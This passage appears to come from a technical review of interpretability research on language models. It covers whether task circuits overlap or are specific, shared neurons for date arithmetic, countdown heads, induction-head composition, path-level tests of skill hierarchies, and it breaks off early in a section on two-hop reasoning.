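Li and Subramani object that two circuits may overlap because every task needs certain parts, not because the tasks share an algorithm. They studied addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice version of the colour task, and easy and hard science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every node and kept the top 10 percent as the circuit for that prompt. The task's circuit consists of the nodes in at least half of its prompt circuits.

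Their measure of consistency is reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Suppose a task has four prompts:

| Prompt | Its circuit | Nodes in the task circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | A, B, C, F | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | A, B, D, G | 3 of 4 |

Only A, B, C and D appear in at least two prompts, so they form the task circuit. Reuse is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.81.

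The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when other tasks' circuits are ablated. Suppose accuracy on addition falls by 60 points without the addition circuit, and by 50 and 68 points when the circuits for two other tasks are ablated separately. The average for the other circuits is 59, so the gap is 1 point, and the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition. If ablating the other two circuits had reduced accuracy on addition by only 10 and 20 points, the gap would be 45 points.

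| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

When the nodes are heads and whole MLP blocks, a task's prompts mostly use the same circuit, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. When the nodes are neurons, different prompts use mostly different neurons, but the circuits are specific to their tasks, except for IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This specificity is more informative than that of the masks in the experiment on one fact in six tasks, because those masks were trained to leave other tasks intact and these circuits were not.

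The measured overlap also depends on the attribution method. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when EAP-IG found both. Changing the method therefore changed these circuits more than changing the task did. One reason is that EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks much higher than RelP does, especially in the Gemma models. Li and Subramani's version of RelP also takes its gradient on the contrast prompt, which corresponds to restoring values instead of corrupting them and could add to the disagreement.

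### Why the size of the parts matters

An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons. If one task uses 50 of them and another uses a different 50, the tasks share a node if the whole block counts as one node, but not if each neuron is a separate node. Almost any task needs most of the MLP blocks. In this model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

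The three shared attention heads also seem to have general roles. One sent 76 percent of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text, as heads often do when they have little effect. Another attended to the tokens most relevant to the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI.

The lack of specificity at this level may be more a property of MLP blocks than of attention heads. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and setting all of them to zero would probably ruin any task. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the task circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. The model has only 26, so any two sets of 23 must share at least 20, whatever the tasks are. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads when they compared names and colours, so Li and Subramani's result does not directly contradict theirs.

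Results differed somewhat for smaller circuits. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 percent of nodes, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. They also split each pair of task circuits into shared and unshared nodes, this time counting only nodes that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the nodes that only addition used cut accuracy by 95 percent on addition and 25 percent on other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the shared nodes did the most damage, and the unshared nodes were not clearly specific.

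The low consistency of neuron circuits is partly due to the cut-off. The top 10 percent of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B is about 23,000 per prompt, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject–verb agreement in a larger Llama model. Many of the 23,000 probably contribute little and change from prompt to prompt for unimportant reasons. But a stricter cut-off does not solve the problem, because neurons were much less consistent than heads and blocks at every circuit size from 1 to 30 percent. The few neurons that do recur matter a great deal. In circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating an equal number of random neurons, by an average of 49 percent of the model's normal accuracy.

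Another possible reason is that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, so Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders.

| Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91–100%, depending on the task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
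| Average size of a task circuit | about 23 | about 2,200 | 226 |

Circuits made of features were a tenth the size of circuits made of neurons and equally specific, but only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4 to 41 percent. Using four times as many features did not improve consistency on any of the three tasks tested, so mixed meanings in neurons probably don't fully explain the inconsistency.

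In the IOI task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, and a drop of 12 makes the name about 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. Different names may well need different features even if the model follows the same procedure each time, so low consistency does not necessarily mean that the model lacks a general method.

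### Easy and hard questions

The science questions come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy set and a "challenge" set that requires more complex inference. Comparing the two sets tests whether harder questions have larger circuits. The table shows the sizes of the task circuits that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG.

| Model | Accuracy, easy / hard | Heads and blocks, easy / hard | Neurons, easy / hard |
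|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 82% / 57% | 23 / 23 | 460 / 173 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 92% / 77% | 23 / 22 | 475 / 199 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85% / 69% | 56 / 55 | 384 / 200 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 88% / 76% | 58 / 57 | 284 / 160 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% / 84% | 95 / 94 | 463 / 276 |

The circuits for the easy and hard ARC questions have practically the same number of heads and blocks, but the hard circuit has fewer neurons in every model, and RelP gives the same ordering. Most neurons in the hard circuit also belong to the easy one. In Gemma 2 2B, the easy circuit has 460 neurons and the hard circuit has 173. Their overlap, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both circuits, was at least 0.35 in every model. The two circuits in Gemma 2 2B therefore share at least 164 neurons, more than 90 percent of the hard circuit. In the other four models,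 the same calculation gives at least two-thirds.

The task circuit contains only the nodes that recur across prompts, so it could be smaller for hard questions because those questions are more varied. Its size does not show that each hard question needs fewer neurons, because Li and Subramani kept the top 10 percent of nodes for every prompt, regardless of difficulty. A fair test would be to find the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed level of faithfulness on each question.

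The contrast prompts also limit the experiment, because they repeat the same question with the answer options reordered. Both versions require the same scientific knowledge and reasoning, and only the letter of the correct option changes. The experiment is therefore suited to finding the parts of the model that connect an answer to its letter, which easy and hard questions both need. It could miss the parts that handle what makes a question hard. It also cannot show whether hard questions use longer paths, because the circuits are lists of nodes, and the paths between them were not measured.

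### Neurons shared by similar tasks

Li and Subramani's neuron circuits barely overlapped except for the two ARC tasks, but most of their other tasks have little in common. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found more sharing in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which compared 46 tasks, many of them related, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They divided the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. For each task, they used gradients to find the most important 0.1 percent of the MLP neurons.

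Two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 percent on average, compared with 3.0 percent for two tasks in different domains. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap alone, they largely recovered the four domains. They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from an altered version of the problem and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
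|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Tasks in a domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues found that the similarity of the prompts did not fully explain the information in the overlap. In GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. Even so, at an overlap of 12.9 percent, about seven out of eight neurons in the two sets belonged to only one task.

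Tasks can also be related even when their circuits share few parts. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for five formal language tasks, such as those involving grammar, with circuits for five functional ones, such as those involving reasoning. The formal circuits did not overlap especially much with one another, but they were better at performing one another's tasks. Counting shared parts alone would therefore have underestimated how similar they were.

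### Shared heads that respond to different facts

A shared part can also behave differently when the task changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models prompts stating whether each of the connections A to B, B to C, and A to C was present. One instruction asked whether there was a path from A through B to C, and another asked whether A connected directly to C. Even with the same connections, nudging a head affected later heads differently under the two instructions. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on another more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on a standardised scale.

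Mohapatra and Bassett then changed the task by editing the model's activations. They used two simpler instructions, one asking only about the first fact and the other only about the second, and computed the average difference between the early activations under each. They added this difference to a run whose written instruction still asked about the first fact. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered about the second fact instead, and two of the same later heads now responded more to changes in that fact.

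The connection between the two heads changed too, but by different amounts in the two models. Mohapatra and Bassett fitted one linear map from the earlier head to the later one before the switch and another after it. Using the map for the current condition instead of the average of the two maps reduced the prediction error by 53.6 percent in Gemma but only 5.0 percent in Qwen. At least in Qwen, the heads could reasonably be described as doing one computation, reading a fact, with the instruction determining which fact, though a list of shared heads would not be enough to test that description.

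### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

Moving an intermediate result from one task to another gives better evidence that the tasks share a computation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, which might lead one to expect it to move six steps around the circle.

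The model does the addition at the last token position, in the MLP block of layer 18. For each task, Feucht and colleagues trained a small set of directions in the residual stream to carry one variable, such as the starting month or the answer. Just before this MLP block, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately, with more than 95 percent success. Just after the block, the success rate for changing the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the answer had become available.

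They then copied the result from one task into another. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction, from the question about August into a plain sum, made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across month questions, copying in this direction worked in just over 60 percent of cases and never made the model output a month.

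Some of the wrong answers show that the model adds and converts the total to a month in separate steps. The model fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result from month questions the model had answered incorrectly into plain sums, the model gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63 percent of cases. It had often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month.

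The researchers traced most of the addition to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in this MLP block. They selected neurons whose output vector d points strongly into the directions R that carry the answer:

‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖ > 0.4

This gave 28 neurons for plain addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Except for one hours neuron, all the neurons for the last three tasks were also among the 28 for addition. The addition neurons missing from the month and weekday sets mainly help with larger numbers, which these tasks rarely need.

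| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons active in this block | The 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

The neurons work in groups, and each group represents the sum as a position on a dial. On a dial with period T, the number n is at

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

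A dial with a period of 10 puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same position, so it gives the last digit. A dial with a period of 2 only separates odd from even. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which falls at 0 on the dial of period 2 and at 2 on the dials of periods 5, 10 and 20. The model also uses periods of 50 and 100 for larger sums. It has no group with a period of 7, 12 or 24, although we would expect one if the model moved directly around a week, a year or a day. Setting only the two odd–even neurons to zero shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

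This sharing of single neurons seems to conflict with the task-specific neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found. But how specific a circuit looks depends on which tasks it is compared with. None of their other five tasks is built around adding numbers, so a circuit that adds numbers in any task would have looked specific to their addition task.

The account covers only one step of the computation in one model. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, and they did not test questions that count backwards. The model also does not depend entirely on the 28 neurons. Without them, it still answered half of the hour questions correctly, compared with about 4 percent for guessing.

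### Counting down to the end

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a part of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that tracks how much remains before a target length. They began by asking for sentences with a set length and final word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope".

To find where the model keeps the requested length, the researchers used pairs of requests that differed only in the number of words they asked for, such as six and ten. They stopped the ten-word sentence after five words and replaced the activations at the token "-word" in "10-word" with those from the six-word request. The logit of "telescope" rose sharply, as if the sentence were about to end. The effect began around layer 4 and nearly disappeared after layer 18, which suggests that later positions look up the length at layer 18.

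Three attention heads in that layer had noticeable outputs from the "-word" token. One responded most strongly early in the sentence, one from the middle onwards, and one at the very end. Their combined output grew steadily and peaked just before the target length in both short and long sentences.

The model can also infer an unstated length. In another experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and the beginning of a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt whose strings were 10 to 24 characters long. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. The vectors that the three heads use to look up a length were also similar for sentences, random strings and DNA sequences. Their arrangement resembled one that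 earlier work found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to determine where to break lines of text.

To look for other uses, the researchers built a detector from the output of the attention layer near the end of sentences. They ran it on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and 5,000 chat conversations. It responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, fixed-length cryptographic hashes, and cells in text tables. It also responded while the model processed haikus and sequences of coin tosses.

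The range of uses is wide, but the evidence is weaker than for the 28 addition neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the three heads by the size of their outputs. The patching experiments show where the model stores a length, which is indirect evidence that these heads do the counting. The examples from ordinary text were hand-picked from places where the detector was active, and activity alone does not show that the model relied on the countdown there.

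### Transplants between circuits

Overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether tasks share a computation if circuits with few parts in common can use one another's activations. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with seven tasks that involve cycles, including weekdays, months, musical notes and positions on a clock. Each question involved moving one or two steps forwards or backwards. For each task, they trained a separate mask over the MLP neurons of one layer. The median overlap between the resulting circuits was only 0.122.

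In each pair of tasks, one was the donor and the other was the target. For example, the target question might ask for the month after June, while the donor is the weekday task.

1. Run the June question with the neurons of the weekday circuit set to zero. The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer falls, say from 4 to 1.
2. Choose a weekday at about the same point in its cycle. June is 5/12 of the way through the year and Thursday 3/7 of the way through the week, counting January and Monday as zero.
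3. Run the question about the day after Thursday and copy its values for those neurons into the June question. If the lead rises to 3, the restoration score is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67.
4. Repeat with a donor that makes a different move, such as two days before Thursday.

Across the 42 ordered pairs of tasks, donors that made the same move as the target scored an average of 0.651 higher than donors that made a different one (95 percent confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). Activations from one task can therefore help with another even when the two circuits share few neurons, if both tasks make the same move.

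The other two controls make it doubtful that the circuits themselves are responsible. One used the same move but started half a cycle away, and the other used random neurons in place of the circuit. Desai and Pendharkar report that the matched donor beat the average of all three controls by 0.252, so its advantages over the three add up to 0.756. The donor with the wrong move accounts for 0.651 of that. If all the averages cover the same comparisons, this leaves 0.105 for the other two controls, an average of about 0.05 each, so starting from the wrong day or using random neurons made little difference on average.

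The transplanted values may mostly encode the instruction to move one step forwards, spread over many neurons in the layer. This would fit another of the paper's results: how similarly two circuits affected the circular representation did not predict how well a transplant worked (the correlation was 0.031). Also, only three of the seven circuits still met the original standard for sufficiency on new wordings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these tasks represent the move in a similar way than it is that one task's circuit can replace another's.

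## Are circuits for complex tasks built from circuits for simple ones?

Researchers have shown that circuits for complex tasks are built from circuits for simple ones in the case of a few small mechanisms, most clearly the induction head. The evidence is much weaker for broader skills and for large pretrained models. To establish this, researchers have to show that the model does the simple computation on its way to the complex answer, and that the answer depends on it. Finding shared parts is not enough, because the circuits for two tasks can overlap without either being a building block of the other.

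### Five separate claims

A survey by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, sorts earlier findings under several hypotheses, three of which are relevant here: that knowledge is located in modular regions, that it lies in the connections between parts, and that models reuse parts when they apply what they have memorised. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, add a hierarchy, which combines a claim about where skills are located with a claim about what their circuits contain.

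| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Modular regions | a small set of parts holds a given piece of knowledge | removing any small set either spares the knowledge or damages much else too |
| Connections | the knowledge depends on which parts pass information to which | the model still recalls the fact when the parts remain but the edges between them are cut |
| Reuse | a complex task uses some of a simple task's parts for the same job | the shared parts do different jobs, or the complex task does not need them |
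| Layer order | simple skills sit in earlier layers than complex ones | a simple skill depends on late layers |
| Inclusion | the complex circuit contains the simple one | most of the simple circuit's edges are missing from the complex one |

The survey presents the second hypothesis as a correction of the first, but both can be true. It cites a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that can produce "an" or "a", which fits the idea of regions. A model fails to recall a country's language when the last position can't attend to the country's name, which fits the idea of connections.

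Reuse is a weaker claim than inclusion, because two tasks can share components without either task's circuit containing the other's. For example, the survey describes retrieval heads, found in four model families, that are used in both long-context tasks and chain of thought. Self-repair complicates tests of both claims, because when a simple circuit is removed, backup components may take over and let the model still perform a complex task that normally uses that circuit.

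### The induction head step by step

The induction head is the clearest case of one operation built on another. In the sequence "A B C D A", the model should predict B, because B followed the first A. In the circuit that Elhage and colleagues described, a previous-token head adds a trace of the first A to the embedding of B at B's position. At the last position, the induction head compares a query formed from the current A with the key at every position and copies the token at the best match, which is B.

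Leaving out scaling and the other terms in the residual stream, the attention score for the position of B is

score = (W_Q e_A) · (W_K e_B) + (W_Q e_A) · (W_K t_A)

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that turn the stream into queries and keys. The second term is large when the trace matches the current token. Suppose a match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0. The softmax then gives the position of B a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or 97 percent.

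Neither head could do this alone. The previous-token head does not detect repetition. Without the traces, the later head could find the earlier A but not the token that came after it.

The trace works here by entering the later head's key, but one head's output can enter another in three ways:

- **Query:** it changes what a position looks for. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, which turns their attention away from the repeated name.
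- **Key:** it changes which queries a position attracts, as in the induction head.
- **Value:** it changes what the later head carries away, without changing where that head attends.

A head could also do induction through its query. One head would attend from the current A to the earlier A and copy its position, and a later head would use that position to attend to the next token. *Induction heads—illustrated* explains that this can't work directly in models that supply positions only to queries and keys, because the values contain no position to copy. Such models might recover the position in some other way, but the guide reports no known evidence that they do.

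### Why whole paths are expensive to test

A claim that one skill feeds into another is a claim about a path, whereas most search methods test single edges. Patching the edge from part a to part b changes b's output, and that change then spreads along every route that leaves b. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, remove only one path, a → b → c → output, by passing a correction along it. If f is the function a part computes and x is its normal input, the corrections are

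Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

The final step adds Δc to the residual stream before the output. Suppose b outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1. It normally receives 2 from a and 1 from elsewhere, so it outputs 2. Without a's contribution it outputs 0, so Δb = −2. If c halves its input, Δc = −1. The other routes from b keep their normal values.

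Testing one path takes little computation, since each component on it runs again only once, but there are too many paths to test them all. A path can cross a layer of GPT-2 small in 26 ways: it can skip the layer, pass through one of the 12 heads, pass through the MLP block, or pass through a head and then the MLP block. Over 12 layers, that gives 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion paths. Only 300 of them use a single layer, but 41,250 use two and about 3.4 million use three. These counts would be higher if they separated each head's query, key and value inputs or distinguished token positions.

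Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the output and extend only the partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends, which can be false. If two complete paths end in the same partial path and contribute +3 and −3, that partial path may appear to have no effect.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5 percent of the nodes in the circuit found by hand but only 47.6 percent of its edges. Its distance score on the *MIB* benchmark was 0.02, where 0 is best. In Qwen-2.5, the distance rose to 0.57, not far from the 0.72 for random edges. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges because the larger model has many more possible paths.

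### Does in-context learning contain induction?

Chen and colleagues used paths to test the hierarchy directly in GPT-2 small. They compared three skills: passing on the previous token, induction, and in-context learning, in which the model infers a task from examples in the prompt.

Their first step splits each layer into its 26 routes and treats each as a separate component. An MLP block is nonlinear, so they add a compensation term to make the pieces sum to the true output:

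MLP(a + x) = MLP(a) + MLP(x) + compensation

Here a is the attention output and x is the layer's input. The equation is exact because it puts the whole joint effect of a and x into a term that isn't assigned to any path. This seriously limits its use for studying composition, since one obvious way to combine skills is through a neuron that responds only to a combination of two signals.

The second step prunes the graph for each text, and the third identifies paths specific to the skill. Each text has two altered versions, one in which the skill does not occur and one with only the last token. A path's score is the share of texts for which it survives pruning on the original but on neither altered version. If a path survives on 80 of 100 originals, but also survives on at least one altered version for 15 of those 80 texts, it scores 0.65. Chen and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.6 to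 0.7 worked best.

The published version, *Skill Path* (2026), reports that the components receiving the most previous-token paths are in the early layers, those for induction are in the early and middle layers, and those for in-context learning are in nearly all layers. But the lists for the previous-token skill and for induction both include two components in the last layer, which the plots of how components spread across layers leave out. The previous-token skill, the simplest of the three, may therefore start in the early layers but not finish there.

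To test whether the paths matter, the researchers removed them and counted how often the model still made its original prediction.

| Paths removed | Predictions unchanged, across six sets of texts |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 50 random paths | 46–62% |
| 500 random paths | 18–30% |
| All paths for one skill or task (325 to 622 paths) | 0–8% |

Removing the 325 previous-token paths did more damage than removing 500 random ones, so the chosen paths matter more than random paths. But the damage was not specific to the skill. Without the paths for counting objects, the model kept its original prediction on almost none of the texts about sentiment. Removing a complex skill's paths may break a simple skill because they include the simple skill's paths, or because they include paths that almost any prediction needs.

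The two versions of the study also describe different pruning methods. The 2024 version removes edges by setting them to zero on individual texts, while the 2026 version uses ACDC with contrast values on groups of ten. Both report identical ablation results, so it is unclear which method produced them.

The main evidence for inclusion is the overlap between skills. These are the figures with ACDC as the pruning method:

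| Pair | Overlap of ordinary circuits | Overlap of skill paths |
|---|---|---|
| Induction, previous token | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| In-context learning, previous token | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| In-context learning, induction | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Year comparison, previous token | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Year comparison, induction | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Year comparison is a useful control because its low overlap with induction shows that the method does not find high overlap everywhere. The four other pruning methods gave similar results. However, the measured overlap does not show that the induction circuit includes the previous-token circuit. Chen and colleagues define overlap as the share of the first skill's edges that also occur in the second, so their result means that 74 percent of induction edges belong to the previous-token skill. Inclusion would require most previous-token edges to belong to induction.

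The definition may be backwards, but the numbers don't fit that reading well either. If induction contained 74 percent of the previous-token edges and year comparison contained 68 percent, at least 42 percent of those edges would be in both. These shared edges would have to be among the 13 percent of induction edges that year comparison contained, so induction would need at least 3.2 times as many edges as the previous-token skill (0.42 / 0.13). It has only 1.4 times as many paths, 466 compared with 325.

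The stated definition is also awkward because it would require the 325 previous-token paths to contain 81 percent of the edges in 589 in-context paths that spread over nearly all the layers. Paths can share edges, so neither reading is impossible, but the figures only weakly support inclusion until someone reports the overlap in both directions. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one model.

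### What a union of circuits proves

Another approach is to merge two circuits and see whether the result can do a third task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a model of 58 million parameters from scratch on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. The model has an encoder, which reads the instruction and the string, and a decoder, which writes the result. Six of the operations take a single string:

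| Operation | Result for "A B C D" |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, they learned a mask that selects individual neurons in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and replaced each unselected neuron's activation with its average. On four small transformers with known circuits, the method recovered every neuron correctly.

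They then took the union of two masks, which keeps every neuron in either circuit. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can do the echo task, but their union did it with 78 percent accuracy. The union of swap and reverse reached 33 percent on shift. But merging the reverse circuit with the swap circuit lowered accuracy on the reverse task from 96 to 45 percent.

The merged circuits do not perform echo or shift by carrying out one known operation after the other. No sequence of repeat and reverse can produce an echo of "A B C D", which has five symbols. Reversing a string keeps its length and repeating doubles it, so a string of four symbols can never become one of five. Swap and reverse cannot produce shift either, because applying them to "A B C D" in any order gives only the original string, "D B C A", "D C B A" or "A C B D".

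A simpler explanation is that the union happens to include enough of the neurons the model uses for echo. The full model is the largest possible union and does all ten tasks, so some unions must gain abilities as they grow. One could rule this explanation out by adding the same number of randomly chosen neurons to the repeat circuit and checking that it still fails at echo. Mondorf and colleagues suggest instead that merging shifts one circuit's activations towards a state from which the model can do another of its tasks. Either way, a working union shows that those neurons are sufficient under those conditions, but not whether the intact model takes such steps or in what order.

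The same study has better evidence that one circuit can include another. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap also do well on copy, while the copy circuit does poorly on their tasks. The copy circuit is the smallest of the ten and lies largely inside the others. Rai and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a Llama model, where a circuit for adding three numbers could also add two, but a circuit for adding two could not add three. We would expect both results if the harder task includes the easier one.

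Overlap alone again poorly predicted how well circuits transfer between tasks. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift share more neurons with one another than most pairs do, but they transfer less well than other circuits. For each pair of these three, 36 to 42 percent of the neurons found in either circuit are in both. Averages over a whole output can also be misleading. The copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for faithfulness on the swap task, but 0.01 on the tokens where copying and swapping give different answers.

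Because this model learned only string editing, its circuits may be more modular than those of a model trained on ordinary text. There is some evidence from pretrained models, however. *CircuitTree* (2026) cites earlier work in which the union of two GPT-2 circuits largely preserved performance on both original tasks, though the union was not tested on a new task. *CircuitTree* itself merged 39 circuits from a classifier of English speech sounds, based on the pretrained speech model HuBERT. The merged circuit could classify syllables, although none of the 39 had been selected for that task. Syllables are made of speech sounds, so this merger fits the structure of its task better than combining repeat and reverse fits the structure of echo. But a union of 39 circuits also has many more chances to include whatever the harder task needs.

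### One rule for many functions

A model can also combine functions without a separate circuit for each one. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers that learns new functions from its prompt. Suppose the prompt states that A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and gives one example of a function S, in which "B S D" becomes "pink blue pink". The correct answer for "A S B" is then "blue red blue".

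1. The circuit first turns the example into positions. "Pink" corresponds to D, the third symbol in "B S D", and "blue" to B, the first. The function becomes the pattern 3, 1, 3.
2. It then labels the colours by the question. In "A S B", A is first and B is third, so red gets the label 1 and blue gets the label 3.
3. The decoder goes through the pattern and outputs the colour with each label: blue, red, blue.

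In the second step, a chain of heads passes information through both a value and a key. One encoder head sends each symbol's position in the question to the copies of that symbol elsewhere in the prompt. That output enters the value of a second head, which passes the position to the matching colour. The result enters the key of the decoder's output head, which can then find the colour labelled 3. Tang and colleagues traced the chain by averaging out all the encoder heads except one and checking how well the output head still attended to the right colour.

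The model solved 94 percent of 2,000 test problems that used combinations of symbols and functions not in its training set, although it could have seen some of the individual functions before. Tang and colleagues could also steer its answers predictably by editing activations, and they found the same circuit in a model with different settings.

This model uses the same heads to apply any function of this kind, and a pattern of positions in the activations distinguishes one function from another. This is a strong form of reuse, but it means there is no circuit for S, and a search for one region per function would find nothing. Language models may apply relations such as "capital of" differently, since they have to store them in their weights, whereas this model reads each function from the prompt. The account also covers only a minimal set of attention heads, leaving out the MLP blocks and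 some redundant heads.

### Composite tasks in pretrained models

Even when a task has two obvious steps, whether a model solves it by composing them can depend on the examples that come before the question. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained models on a task that applies one exponential function after another in modular arithmetic. Some of the training sequences began with examples of each function alone, then moved to examples of the two combined. This led the models to solve the combined task more compositionally.

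The best evidence in large pretrained language models is probably the shared adder that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Copying a plain sum into a month question makes the model answer with the matching month. This shows a simple computation inside a more complex one far more directly than overlap does, though only for a single step in one model.

Testing the hierarchy more widely would require many composite tasks with known parts. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which models learn, provides a suitable set. It has 53 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a word in upper case, and 38 composite tasks made by chaining simple operations. If a model turns "France" into "PARIS" by combining the circuits for those two simple tasks, ablating either circuit should make it fail the composite task, while ablating the circuit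 for an unrelated task should not. Replacing the intermediate result "Paris" with "Rome" should also change the answer to "ROME".

The last test matters most because it checks which parts the model uses, not just which are active. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studies composed tasks in models with about a billion parameters. Its title makes the same distinction, that a part can respond selectively to a task without causing the model's answer.

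## Does a model answer a two-step question one step at a time?

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it could go directly from Dallas to Austin. There is good evidence that models often answer two-hop questions in two steps, because they represent the intermediate answer, and changing that representation changes the final answer. But a direct route can operate at the same time, models show no sign of an intermediate answer on some tasks, and on longer chains the final answer sometimes becomes readable before the result of the first step.

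### The step-by-step view

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, call the step-by-step view the hop-aligned circuits hypothesis. If e₀ is the entity in the question and r₀, r₁ and so on are the relations, each hop produces the next entity:

eᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ(eᵢ, rᵢ)

Each lookup Fᵢ has its own set of layers. For the Dallas question, this gives

Texas = F₀(Dallas, state containing)

Austin = F₁(Texas, capital of)

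A layer can use only what earlier parts of the network have produced, so the second lookup has to come after the first. If ℓ(e) is the first layer at which the model represents an entity e, the hypothesis predicts ℓ(Texas) < ℓ(Austin). For a four-hop question, it predicts ℓ(e₁) < ℓ(e₂) < ℓ(e₃) < ℓ(e₄).

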